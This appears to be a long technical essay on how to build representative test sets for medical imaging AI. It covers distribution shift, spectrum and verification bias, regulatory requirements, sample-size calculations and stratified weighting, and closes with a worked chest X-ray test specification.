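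Whether a detector should flag smoke in surgical videos depends on the goal. Cutting tissue with heat produces smoke, and OpenMIBOOD counts smoky frames as changed inputs that a detector should separate from clear ones. Most detectors did this badly. But in many of the frames the smoke was nowhere near the instrument, which is what the classifier mostly relies on. Failing to flag such a frame is a mistake if the goal is to find unfamiliar inputs, though it may be right if the goal is to prevent wrong answers.

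Similarly, a dividing cell in a new type of tumour is still a dividing cell, and the classifier may identify it correctly. A benchmark that scores only whether the detector flags unfamiliar cases can't distinguish a helpful warning from a needless one. To do that, researchers would also have to check whether the classifier was wrong more often on the flagged cases than on the rest.

For individual patients, it seems better to flag likely errors, because doctors have limited time and a flag is useful only if the answer needs checking. Low confidence is a reasonable sign of error for diseases the model was taught, but it can't be the only sign, because the skin and surgical classifiers often gave high confidence to things outside their training. Equipment changes are better handled for the whole department. If a new scanner makes every image look unfamiliar, one message telling staff to check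 the model before they continue using it is much more useful than a thousand separate warnings.

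## Why the test set must resemble clinical use more closely than the training set

A detector whose flags are nearly all correct on a benchmark can raise mostly false alarms in a clinic, because the mix of cases is different. The wrong mix can make any model's test results misleading. Developers can choose the training mix much more freely, because only the test data is used to estimate how the model will perform in the clinic.

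### What each dataset is for

Homeyer and colleagues, writing about tissue slides, say that training data should produce the best possible model and test data should give the most realistic estimate of its performance in routine use. An unrepresentative training set is therefore acceptable if the resulting model works well on patients, but an unrepresentative test set gives a wrong estimate of how well the model will work.

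Developers routinely use their freedom with training data. They show a network the same images of a rare disease repeatedly, rotate, flip and recolour images (data augmentation), and sometimes add synthetic ones. Even irrelevant pictures can help, such as the close-ups of fabric that Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues used for recalibration.

The same techniques are harmful in a test set. Homeyer and colleagues say that synthetic images cannot replace real ones in testing, because the programs that make them rely on simplified models of how real slides vary. Suppose a program draws every air bubble as a neat circle. A classifier could handle all the circles and still fail on real bubbles, so its test score would be too high. If the developers put the circles in the training data instead, the classifier might be no better with real bubbles, but a test on real slides would reveal this.

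Developers can discover a bad decision about the training data by testing the model well, but they have no comparable way to discover a bad decision about the test data until doctors are using the model on patients.

A training set mainly needs to include every important kind of case often enough for the model to learn it, but P_train(*x*, *y*) can otherwise be very different from P_use(*x*, *y*). A test set also needs the right proportions, so either P_test(*x*, *y*) must equal P_use(*x*, *y*) or the developers must know how to weight the test cases to correct for the difference.

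### Why more cases don't correct a skewed test

Suppose a model reads 98% of easy X-rays correctly and 60% of hard ones. Its developers collect their test set at an outpatient clinic, where 80% of the X-rays are easy. A hospital then uses the model on its wards, where only half are easy. The model's error rate is 9.6% on the test set and 21% on the wards.

Write *R*_test for the error rate at the clinic, *R*_use for the error rate on the wards, and *R̂* for the error rate the developers measure on *n* X-rays from the clinic. Their estimate is wrong by

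*R̂* − *R*_use = (*R̂* − *R*_test) + (*R*_test − *R*_use).

The first bracket is sampling error, the luck of which clinic X-rays ended up in the test. Its typical size is the square root of *R*_test(1 − *R*_test)/*n*, which comes to 2.9 percentage points for 100 X-rays and 0.3 points for 10,000. The second bracket is the gap between the clinic and the wards. It is −11.4 points however many X-rays the developers collect, because *n* doesn't appear in it. The average squared error of the estimate is therefore

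*R*_test(1 − *R*_test)/*n* + (*R*_test − *R*_use)²,

and a larger test set reduces only the first term.

The confidence interval covers only the first term, as it did for the NIH X-rays. With 10,000 clinic X-rays, the developers would typically report an accuracy of about 90.4%, with an interval from 89.8% to 91.0%, even though the model's accuracy on the wards is 79%.

A random sample of ward X-rays has sampling error, but no error from differences between the clinic and the wards. With 200 of them, the estimate of the model's performance on the wards would typically be off by 2.9 points. Even 13 would be about as good a guide to the wards as an unlimited supply from the clinic. Thirteen X-rays are too few to justify buying a model, but thousands of extra X-rays from the clinic would do very little to improve the estimate.

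If the developers knew that half the ward X-rays were hard, they could correct their estimate by weighting the easy and hard results equally, which gives 79%. This works only if they can tell which test cases are hard and the clinic's hard X-rays are about as hard as those on the wards, and often neither is certain.

### How a skewed test can favour the worse model

A test that overstates accuracy is still good enough for choosing between models if it overstates every model's accuracy by the same amount. The comparison below adds a second model, B, which is worse than model A on easy X-rays and better on hard ones.

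| | Easy X-rays | Hard X-rays | Clinic (80% easy) | Wards (50% easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 60% | 90.4% | 79.0% |
| Model B | 93% | 75% | 89.4% | 84.0% |

Model A scores one point higher than the other model at the clinic and five points lower on the wards. The two models score the same when 75% of the X-rays are easy, so a small change in that share could reverse which model scores higher.

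The clinic test overstates A's accuracy on the wards by 11.4 points and B's by only 5.4. When only the mix of cases changes, the gap equals the change in the share of hard cases multiplied by how much less accurate the model is on hard cases than on easy ones: 0.3 × 38 points for A and 0.3 × 18 points for B. A test with too few hard cases therefore favors the model whose accuracy drops most on them.

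Collecting more X-rays from the clinic makes the hospital more likely to choose A, the worse model for its use. If the two models make mistakes independently of each other among easy X-rays and among hard ones, A comes out ahead in about 55% of tests with 100 X-rays, 77% of tests with 1,000 and 99% of tests with 10,000.

The same thing can happen before the final test. If the tuning data contain too few hard cases, a version like B may never reach that test. Tuning data are part of development, but they are also used to measure performance, so their mix of cases matters for the same reason.

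Real rankings do change. In the cancer registry that Zhou and colleagues studied, logistic regression overtook a small neural network as the models aged.

### Eighty-six radiology models on new data

Researchers have known for years that algorithms tend to score lower on external data. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) collected 83 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that tested 86 algorithms on both internal and external data. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) did worse on the external data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop was at least 0.05 for 42 of the 86 (49%) and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

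If outside data made no difference, about half the algorithms should have done worse by chance, so 70 of 86 doing worse is strong evidence of a real effect. Distribution shift may not have caused all of it. Developers tend to publish the version with the best internal score, and some of that score is luck, which doesn't carry over to new patients. The Yu review covers very different diseases and measures, and its external datasets were usually smaller than the internal ones, so any single drop could be partly noise. Models that failed badly may never have been published.

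Another review, by Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022) in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found similar results. It covered 535 papers from 2015 to 2019, three quarters of which took all their data from a single hospital or a single existing dataset. In the 77 papers where internal and external results could be compared, performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and 60 of the 77 lost 10% or less. The two reviews cover overlapping years and probably many of the same papers, so the second is more a check on the first one's counting than independent evidence.

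According to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, Yu and colleagues found that neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of institutions it came from had a statistically significant effect on how much performance models lost in external validation. With only 86 algorithms, which differed widely, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. But a buyer can't assume that a model will work at a new hospital just because its training set was large.

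The algorithm in the review whose performance improved most on external data was tested on a public set of breast ultrasound images, which its developers described as very straightforward examples. The test set was a poor guide to clinical use, even though it would have met a rule requiring only external data.

### Do models lose their lead away from home?

Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, studied more mature models than most of those in the radiology reviews. They analysed 171 studies, with 209,772 patients, of models that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using, and compared the models' accuracy with that of clinicians on the same cases.

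| Where the test took place | AI | Clinicians | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same country or city as development | 82.9% | 77.3% | < 0.001 |
| Elsewhere | 74.1% | 76.3% | 0.45 |
| All studies | 81.7% | 77.8% | < 0.001 |

AI may well outperform clinicians on data similar to its training data and lose that advantage on other data. This is the usual interpretation of the results, but the numbers are less reliable than they look.

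The clinicians' average for all studies, 77.8%, is higher than their average in either group, which is impossible if every study belonged to one group or the other. Seven studies drew their patients from several countries and may not have fitted either group. Either the clinicians in those seven did so well that they raised the overall average, or one of the figures is wrong.

A *P* value of 0.45 also doesn't show that AI and clinicians were equally accurate elsewhere, only that the difference could easily be chance, which is a likely result when there are few studies. The relevant test would directly compare the AI's lead of 5.6 points near home with its deficit of 2.2 points elsewhere, but the published results don't include one. The same caution applies to lower-middle-income countries, where AI scored 76.7% and clinicians 82.2%. Chen and colleagues treat this as performance on a par with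 clinicians because the difference was not significant, but only about eight groups of patients came from such countries, so a serious deficit is quite possible.

The comparison is also between different studies, which tested different sets of models. If the models tested abroad were older or were given harder tasks, their accuracy would be lower for reasons unrelated to distance. The clinicians' accuracy was nearly the same in both groups, which suggests that the cases were about equally hard, but the clinicians were different too.

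Chen and colleagues classify a test as near home if it took place in the same country or city as development, and as elsewhere if it took place in another country or city. These geographic categories overlap, since a model built in Boston and tested in San Francisco fits both.

Even a clear rule about distance would be a rough substitute for measuring shift. X-rays differed between two departments of Mount Sinai, and a software update alone disrupted Mia's performance. Google's mammography system, however, worked well at five English services after training on data from many countries. Geography is practical to use because nearly every paper reports it. It probably correlates, on average, with differences in patients, equipment and habits, so the result is worth taking seriously as a hint. To learn why a particular model lost accuracy, researchers would have to record what changed, such as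 the scanner, the share of sick patients or the severity of their disease.

### What regulators ask of test data

In its 2022 guideline, China's medical device regulator (the NMPA) asks manufacturers to balance the distribution of cases in the training set but requires the tuning and test sets to match the real-world distribution, according to Liu and Yu.

The Chinese guideline that the 2022 one replaced, *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点* (roughly, "Key review points for deep learning decision-support software"), had the same rule in more detail. The regulator barred any case from appearing in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets. Manufacturers could use augmentation to enlarge small groups in the training and tuning data. The regulator advised against doing this in the test set and asked anyone who did to analyze the risks. Clinical trials had to take place at hospitals other than the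 main sources of training data, preferably at many hospitals across a wide area.

Balancing the training data is fine when it improves the model, but sometimes it doesn't, so the argument doesn't support requiring it in general. It is more important that the test data represent clinical use.

Liu and Yu point out that a company can control its model's score by adjusting the test data. The NMPA addresses this with the "assessment dataset", a certified collection that the manufacturer never sees. An independent laboratory runs the test, and the same collection can be used for all products for the same disease. Testing this way is voluntary, but it counts in a product's favour. The older guideline required such a collection to match the epidemiology of the disease and to be much larger than any single test. Each test would draw cases at random in the same proportions, and the owners would regularly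 replace some of the cases. Public datasets didn't qualify, because a manufacturer could already have seen them.

In its draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA divides the duties less sharply. It asks manufacturers to explain how their development and test data represent the patients the device is for, and to keep the test data independent. The FDA put the final version on its B-list, the lower of its two lists of guidance priorities. Rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper to seek views on how to evaluate generative AI devices before they go on sale and monitor them afterwards.

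The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* in 2025. Its principles call for data that represent the intended patients, test sets independent of training sets, and testing under clinically relevant conditions. The principles are not law, and each country decides whether and how to apply them.

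Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets the same standard for training, validation and test data in high-risk systems. All three must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, in view of the system's purpose. They must also take account of the setting where people will use the system. Developers may meet some of these requirements with a combination of datasets. This is sensible for training but a weakness for testing, because a representative training set does not correct a skewed test set.

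The Act, as adopted in 2024, would apply these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2, 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers need to check which date is in force.

None of these texts gives a measure of how closely a test set must resemble clinical use. Homeyer and colleagues say researchers still need to work out criteria for when a test set is representative enough. Until they do, a manufacturer and a regulator can interpret "representative" quite differently.

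### What FDA device files disclose

Hospitals can't easily judge a device's test results, because the public files often don't describe the test. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the public information on all 903 AI devices that the FDA listed at the end of August 2024. About three quarters were for radiology.

| Public information | Devices or studies |
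|---|---|
| Reports a clinical performance study | 505 of 903 (55.9%) |
| States that there was no such study | 218 of 903 (24.1%) |
| Study was retrospective | 193 of 505 (38.2%) |
| Study was prospective | 41 of 505 (8.1%) |
| Study was randomised | 12 of 505 (2.4%) |
| Gives sensitivity | 183 of 505 (36.2%) |
| Gives an AUROC | 82 of 505 (16.2%) |
| Gives results by sex | 145 of 505 (28.7%) |
| Gives results by age group | 117 of 505 (23.2%) |

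The remaining 180 devices, a fifth of the total, are in neither of the first two rows. Retrospective, prospective and randomised studies together account for fewer than half of the 505 devices that had a study.

These files are summaries, and the FDA's reviewers see more than the public does. Some of the devices also don't diagnose anything. A program that sharpens MRI scans has no diagnostic sensitivity to measure, and a bench test may be reasonable evidence that it works. So the audit doesn't show that half of these devices are untested or unsafe.

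A hospital can find out little about a device before buying it. To compare the device's test cases with its own patients, the hospital would want to know at least the ages of the people in the test set, which machines made the images, and what share of the people had the disease. Fewer than a quarter of the studies gave results by age. If a study reports a sensitivity of 95% without describing its cases, that result could come from model A at the clinic or from a much better model on the wards.

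### Objections

A model learns nothing from even a perfect test set, so some developers would say that all this attention to testing is misplaced. If the training data contain no cases of a disease, a good test will reveal the failure but won't fix it. When cases are scarce, using more of them for testing also leaves fewer for training. Suppose a hospital has 300 X-rays of a rare disease and a model that finds about 80% of such cases. With 100 of the X-rays in the test set, the measured sensitivity would typically be off by 4 points. With 50, it would typically be off by 5.7 points, but the model would have 50 more cases to learn from, which could justify the less precise measurement.

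A test set can closely resemble clinical use while being much smaller than the training set. If the model fails the test, the developers can use its errors to decide which cases to collect next. Once they have used the test set this way, it has become development data and they need a new one.

Many models have no single deployment population, which makes a representative test set harder to build. A company may sell the same program to a village clinic and a cancer centre, and a test set that matched the average of the two would match neither. If the company publishes results for each kind of case, though, each hospital can calculate the accuracy for its own mix of cases. Where 90% of X-rays are easy, model A scores 94.2% and model B 91.2%, so that hospital should choose A, while the hospital where half the X-rays are easy should choose B.

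This solution works only for kinds of case that somebody has recorded. It also assumes that the model does equally well on a given kind of case in every setting, and that assumption failed for Mia after the software update. A hospital would still need to check the model on its own patients. But a company that can't describe even a few typical settings for its product has no basis for claiming an accuracy in any of them.

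Researchers who work on methods have a different complaint, because they use benchmarks to compare ways of training a network and don't claim to predict results in a hospital. A fixed public dataset suits this purpose. Everyone uses the same images, so a difference in scores can't come from different patients, and anyone can repeat the experiment.

That is a good reason to keep public benchmarks, including ones that look nothing like a clinic. A method that is better on every kind of case will score higher whatever the mix of cases. But when a method is better on some kinds and worse on others, its ranking depends on the benchmark's mix. Researchers could address much of this problem by publishing scores for each kind of case along with the average.

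China's assessment datasets are meant to provide a shared benchmark with a realistic mix. They are kept secret, which stops manufacturers from training on them but also stops outsiders from checking the labels. Rafferty and Rajan could find the labelling errors in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert only because outside researchers can access those datasets.

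## How to choose, weight and count the test cases

A company testing a chest X-ray model has to decide which X-rays to collect, how to establish the correct answers, and how many cases it needs. Homeyer and colleagues give advice on all three decisions for tissue slides and say that much of it also applies to radiology.

### From the intended use to a consecutive sample

Once developers have written down the intended use, they can list the ways cases vary. The middle column of the table gives examples from Homeyer and colleagues' list, and the right-hand column adapts them to chest X-rays.

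| Origin | Tissue slides | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Age, ethnicity, disease stage, other illnesses | The same, plus body size and implants |
| Taking the sample or image | Torn or burnt tissue, surgical ink | Lying or standing, a shallow breath, a turned body |
| Preparation | Stain, folds, air bubbles, pen marks | Jewellery, monitor leads, side markers |
| Imaging | Scanner, focus, compression | Machine, exposure, software version, compression |
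| Correct answer | Disagreement between observers, ambiguous cases | The same |

Six hospitals, four makes of X-ray machine, five age groups and ten findings already give 1,200 combinations. Many are very rare, so nobody could collect a fixed number of X-rays for every one. A consecutive sample avoids this problem by including every eligible case that arrived in a set period. Each combination then appears about as often as it does in practice, and the sample also includes kinds of variation that the developers forgot to list.

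Homeyer and colleagues suggest collecting cases at several laboratories in different countries for as long as it takes to get enough, such as a year. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in radiology images, also accepts consecutive cases from each site. *A framework for validating AI in precision medicine* (Tsopra, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) allows random selection as an alternative.

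There is some evidence that the way studies select patients and collect data affects measured accuracy. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) compared 487 studies of many kinds of medical tests using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a sick person tests positive divided by the odds that a healthy person does. The ratio was 1.5 times as high in studies that didn't enroll consecutive patients, and 1.6 times as high in studies that collected their data retrospectively. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an odds ratio of 81. Raising both figures to about 91.7% multiplies that ratio by 1.5, so the average effect is modest.

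Developers have to remove cases outside the intended use, but not cases whose only fault is poor image quality. Homeyer and colleagues want developers to report the criteria they use. A log of exclusions lets readers work out how much the exclusions could have inflated the measured accuracy. Suppose a model reads 95% of 950 X-rays correctly after the developers dropped 50 blurred ones. If it had misread all 50, its accuracy on the full 1,000 would have been 90.3%.

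Developers can then compare the sample's ages, machines and diagnoses with the hospitals' own records. Homeyer and colleagues also describe a test for hidden clues: developers remove the informative part of each image and train a simple model on what remains. If a model can still predict pneumonia with the lungs blacked out, the dataset contains some other clue. Such clues can appear even in a well-chosen sample, because hospitals do use portable X-ray machines more often for very sick people.

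### Obvious disease and healthy volunteers

Comparing patients who have obvious disease with healthy volunteers is quicker, but it usually makes a test look better than it is. Rutjes and colleagues explain that severe disease is easier to detect, which raises sensitivity, and that healthy people cause fewer false alarms, which raises specificity. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) call the variation in a test's performance between groups of patients the "spectrum effect".

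Tseng, Shelly-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*, measured the effect at the Mayo Clinic. Their model looks for severe aortic stenosis, a badly narrowed heart valve, in ECGs, and they took the correct answers from heart ultrasound. They trained one version on the full range of patients, so it had to separate severe stenosis from everything else, including mild and moderate stenosis. They trained another on a simplified group that excluded patients with mild or moderate stenosis or any of several other valve problems.

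| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full range | Full range | 0.87 | 80% | 81% |
| Simplified group | Simplified group | 0.91 | 84% | 84% |
| Simplified group | Full range | 0.86 | 83% | 73% |

If a company had tested the second version only on the simplified group, it would have reported a specificity of 84% for a model that achieves 73% on the full range. About 2.5% of the patients had severe stenosis, so the model would raise 263 false alarms per 1,000 people, rather than the 156 implied by the reported specificity. Sensitivity hardly changed because both groups contain patients with severe disease.

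Milder stenosis can't explain the whole drop in specificity. Patients with milder stenosis made up 9.5% of the test patients without severe stenosis, so even if the model had flagged all the milder cases, specificity would have fallen only to 76%. The rest of the drop must come from the patients with other valve problems. A test set therefore needs people with related diseases as well as mild forms of the target disease.

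Case difficulty can also greatly affect sensitivity. *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (Steiner and Shetty, 2019) reports that radiologists found about 79% of the collapsed lungs in a set of NIH X-rays. The same radiologists found only 52% in a set from an Indian hospital network, probably because those cases were harder.

The size of the spectrum effect is difficult to predict. In Rutjes and colleagues' analysis, comparing severe cases with healthy people multiplied the diagnostic odds ratio by 4.9, but only five studies did this, and the confidence interval was 0.6 to 37.3. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, a review of AI for a bone disease of the hip, found the opposite pattern. Pooled sensitivity was 89% in eight studies with healthy controls and 95% in four whose controls had other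 diseases. Those studies tested different models, so the comparison is much weaker evidence than testing one model on both groups.

### Who decides the correct answer

Homeyer and colleagues recommend using several observers from different hospitals and recording any disagreement they can't resolve. In *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models* (Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues, 2019), three radiologists reviewed every test X-ray and discussed the ones they disagreed about. According to Steiner and Shetty, these discussions were anonymous and online, so that nobody would defer to a senior or forceful colleague. They often confirmed difficult findings that only one radiologist had noticed at first. Nabulsi and colleagues instead took a majority vote of three radiologists. A vote is simpler to organise, but it would have rejected those difficult findings, because the two radiologists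 who missed them would have outvoted the one who noticed them.

Even a perfect panel of experts can report only what the image shows. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* covers 44 studies of AI for infections at the root of a tooth. In 34 of them, the reference standard was a reading of the same image or was unclear. When other researchers checked jaws from cadavers under a microscope, they found that a single digital X-ray had revealed only 27% of the disease, while a three-dimensional scan had revealed 89%. A model that agreed perfectly with people reading those X-rays would have a published sensitivity of 100% but miss almost three quarters of the infections. X-rays did better in other studies, reaching 77% in dogs.

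A biopsy, a laboratory test, a better scan or later follow-up can provide a more independent answer. The choice of reference standard can change which model ranks highest. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a paper on AI for tuberculosis screening, describes a study of migrants in which the program Lunit ranked highest when laboratory tests defined tuberculosis, but another program, CAD4TB, ranked highest when experts judged whether the X-ray looked abnormal. Developers should choose the reference standard that matches the intended use.

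### When only suspicious cases get checked

Doctors don't biopsy people who seem healthy, so a study that includes only people with a confirmed diagnosis will leave out most of the cases the model missed. This causes verification bias. For example, if a model screens 10,100 people and doctors check everyone it flags but only 10% of the others, the study will leave out any cases among the people they didn't check.

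| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all checked | 80 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,500 |
| Not flagged, but checked | 2 | 950 |

The model's real sensitivity is 80% (80 out of 100), but it appears to be 98% (80 out of 82) among the people the doctors checked. Specificity appears too low, at 66% instead of 95%, because the doctors didn't check most of the healthy people the model correctly classified as negative.

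If the doctors chose the 10% at random, the researchers can count each of those people ten times and recover the right answer. But the correction depends on only two sick people. About one in eight random samples would contain no sick people, making the sensitivity look like 100%, and about as many would contain four or more, making it look like 67% or less. Checking more of the unflagged people reduces this uncertainty. If the doctors checked only people with symptoms, multiplying by ten would not work.

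*Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* describes a study that used this kind of design to screen children for rheumatic heart disease. Every child who screened positive had a full heart ultrasound, as did a random sample of those who screened negative. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many of the remaining children had the disease. Without such a sample, a study's estimates depend heavily on its assumptions. In a tuberculosis survey in Lesotho, described in *Beyond overall accuracy*, the estimated prevalence ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how researchers handled people without a confirmed result.

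Follow-up can find missed cancers without extra biopsies, but only seven of the 13 studies in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* linked women with negative results to a cancer registry. The other six counted only cancers detected by screening, so they could miss cancers that both the AI and the radiologists had overlooked.

### Keeping the test set separate

Separating the development and test data by patient is necessary but not sufficient. Homeyer and colleagues report that many published pathology studies put tiles from the same slide in both sets. They also cite research on a large public cancer collection in which accuracy often looked too high when both sets included the same hospitals, and correcting the stain colours did not prevent this. They therefore want test cases to come from patients and hospitals that are not in the development data.

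They would prefer that developers never publish the test set and that an independent body run the test. Developers can still publish a digital fingerprint of the files, which proves that they are unchanged but doesn't reveal the images.

Because good test cases are expensive, companies want to reuse them. The FDA discourages this but lists precautions for companies that do it. The company should draw cases at random from a growing collection, limit how often it uses each one, and retire images from outdated equipment. Anyone who works on the algorithm should see only summary results, and the company should log every access to the data. It should also report results separately for new and reused cases. If the algorithm does much better on the reused cases, its developers have probably tuned it to those cases.

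### How many cases are enough

The number of sick people in the test usually limits how precisely it can measure sensitivity. A common formula, which *Neonatal sepsis* attributes to Buderer (1996), is

*n* = *z*² × *S* × (1 − *S*) / *d*²,

where *n* is the number of sick people, *S* the expected sensitivity and *d* the acceptable margin of error. For a 95% confidence interval, *z* is 1.96. If the expected sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 5 points, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138.3, so the test needs 139 sick people. *What is the significance of a new breast mass* shows the next step, which is to divide by the prevalence. At 1% prevalence, 139 sick people require about 13,900 consecutive cases.

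| Margin for a sensitivity of 90% | Sick people needed | Total at 1% prevalence | Total at 5% | Total at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 3,500 | 700 | 175 |
| ±5 points | 139 | 13,900 | 2,780 | 695 |
| ±2.5 points | 554 | 55,400 | 11,080 | 2,770 |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many cases. These totals produce the required number of sick people only on average, so at 1% prevalence a study should plan for about 16,000 cases to have about a 95% chance of including at least 139 sick people.

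The division by prevalence is easy to skip. *Neonatal sepsis* calculates a requirement of 38 babies with confirmed sepsis but sets the total at 75, which would be enough only if about half had sepsis. Sample size rarely limits the estimate of specificity, because healthy people are plentiful. The test set in *Foretell Ovary*, a study of a blood test for ovarian cancer, had 24 women with invasive cancer and 145 participants without cancer, so the margin of error was about 15 percentage points for sensitivity and 5 for specificity.

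The formula breaks down when a model makes no mistakes, because it then gives a margin of zero. The rule of three covers this case. If a model misses none of *n* sick people, the upper end of the 95% confidence range for its miss rate is about 3/*n*. With 30 people and no misses, the true miss rate could still be near 10%. The rule follows from asking which miss rate *m* would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time:

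(1 − *m*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *m* = 9.5%.

Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take about 300 sick people and no misses.

Small tests may also overstate a model's performance more often than large ones. *Performance of risk prediction models for pancreatic cancer* found that the C-index was often above 0.85 in tests with fewer than 50 cancers, but mostly between 0.75 and 0.80 in tests with more than 300. This may be because researchers are less likely to publish a small study with a poor result.

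All these calculations assume independent cases. Ten X-rays of one patient provide much less information than X-rays of ten patients, so the simplest rule is to use one X-ray per patient.

### Adding rare cases and weighting the results

A purely consecutive sample of 13,900 X-rays may cost too much, and it would still contain only about 14 cases of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. Developers can instead keep a consecutive sample for the overall result and add cases from chosen groups, called strata. The FDA allows developers to add extra diseased or difficult cases, but advises against choosing cases based on how the device performs on them.

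In this enriched sample, each stratum needs its own result. To estimate the overall result in the clinic, developers give every case in stratum *k* the weight

*w*ₖ = *q*ₖ / *p*ₖ,

where *q*ₖ is the stratum's share of the deployment population and *p*ₖ is its share of the test set. The weighted accuracy is the sum of *w*ₖ × *c*ₖ over all strata, divided by the number of test cases, where *c*ₖ is the number of correct answers in stratum *k*. The table uses an invented test of 1,000 X-rays for a model that flags abnormal ones.

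| Stratum | Share in the clinic | Share in the test | Weight | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 40% | 2 | 380 of 400 (95%) |
| Common abnormality | 19% | 40% | 0.475 | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| Rare, dangerous finding | 1% | 20% | 0.05 | 140 of 200 (70%) |

Weighting raises the model's accuracy from 86% (860 of the 1,000 X-rays) to 92.9%, but lowers its positive predictive value. In the test, 480 of the 500 X-rays it flags are abnormal, or 96%, while the figure in the clinic would be about 81%. The weighted accuracy also does not show that the model misses 30% of the dangerous findings.

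Enriching the test set with the rare finding widens the margin of error for overall accuracy only slightly, from 1.6 points with 1,000 consecutive X-rays to 1.8. The margin for the rare finding shrinks from about 28 points to about 6, because the test set contains 200 such cases instead of about ten.

Majkowska and colleagues used this method on X-rays from the Indian network. They included extra abnormal X-rays in a test set of 1,818, then weighted the results to match the hospital population. The adjusted AUROC was 0.95 for collapsed lung but only 0.72 for nodules and masses.

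Weighting corrects the proportions of the strata but not the cases within them. If the extra collapsed lungs come from a teaching collection, they will probably be too obvious, whatever their weight. If they all come from one specialist hospital, the model may detect the hospital instead of the collapsed lung. Weighting also fails if the clinic's proportions are unknown or estimated wrongly, or if the test set has no cases from a stratum. If a common stratum has only a few test cases, each gets a huge weight, and one lucky answer can change the overall result.

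If doctors take part in the test and notice that disease is unusually common, they may look harder for it or call more cases positive. The FDA calls this context bias, and weighting the cases can't remove it.

### Diseases outside the model's list

Some patients in a consecutive sample will have a disease outside the model's known classes. They should stay in the sample, with "other" as the correct answer, because such patients will also appear in clinical use.

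A test set will usually have too few cases of diseases absent from the training data to measure how well the model handles them. A company can add more by removing several diseases from the training data and testing the model on each separately, as Nabulsi and colleagues did with tuberculosis. The images of these diseases should come from the same machines as the rest of the test set, so that the model can't use differences between scanners to detect them.

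Nobody knows exactly how common these diseases will be, so reporting results for a range of frequencies is better than using a single weight, which would give false precision. If the model in the table flags half the patients with unlisted diseases, it will miss five people in every 10,000 when such diseases affect 0.1% of patients, and 100 when they affect 2%. Overall accuracy would fall only from 92.8% to 92.0%, so the number of missed patients is far more informative.

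The consecutive sample can set an upper limit on how common unlisted diseases are. If none of 3,000 patients has one, the rule of three puts that limit at about 0.1%. The limit applies only to those hospitals in that period, and a new epidemic could make it out of date within weeks.

### An example for chest X-rays

The specification below is for a hypothetical model that flags abnormal X-rays so that radiologists read them sooner. It assumes that 20% of X-rays are abnormal, 0.5% show a collapsed lung without a chest tube, and 1% show a nodule that might be cancer.

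| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Adults in emergency departments and on wards; frontal X-rays from fixed and portable machines; a radiologist still reads every X-ray |
| Abnormal | Any finding that needs treatment or further tests |
| Point of collection | Straight from the machine, before any quality check |
| Hospitals | Six that supplied no training or tuning data, with at least four makes of machine between them |
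| Main sample | The first 1,000 eligible patients at each hospital, in equal batches from all four seasons; one X-ray each |
| Exclusions | Children, side views and images without the lungs; staff log each one with a reason |
| Processing failures | If the model gives no answer, the X-ray counts as unflagged |
| Extra cases | 110 collapsed lungs without a tube and 80 suspicious nodules, from later patients at the same hospitals, to bring each group to about 140 |
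| Weights | About 0.22 for collapsed lungs without a tube, 0.44 for nodules and 1.03 for everything else |
| Unlisted diseases | 30 X-rays of each of five diseases left out of training, from the same hospitals; separate results, with missed patients calculated at frequencies of 0.1%, 0.5% and 2% |
| Correct answers | Three outside radiologists read each X-ray without seeing the model's output, then discuss disagreements anonymously; unresolved cases stay in, and the analysis counts them both ways |
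| Independent check | CT within two days and medical records for the next 90 days, reported separately because doctors order CT mainly for suspicious cases |
| Security | An outside statistician holds the images and answers, logs all access and runs the finished model once, at a fixed threshold |
| Results | Sensitivity, specificity, weighted predictive values and calibration, with confidence intervals; separate results by hospital, machine, age, sex and stratum |
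| Pass mark | Set before the test, for example a lower confidence limit above 80% for sensitivity to collapsed lungs without a tube |

The main sample should contain about 1,200 abnormal X-rays. If the model finds 90% of them, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points overall and 4 points at each hospital. These margins apply only to the six hospitals, and the result at a seventh could be different.

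The radiologists would have to make about 19,000 readings, which is a lot of work, but Nabulsi and colleagues collected 48,877 labels from 31 radiologists. The extra cases of collapsed lung may be harder to obtain, because finding 110 of them would mean searching through about 22,000 more patients. The search should cover CT results and records of chest drains as well as X-ray reports, because the X-ray reports leave out the collapsed lungs that the first radiologist missed.

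## What stress tests and synthetic cases can add

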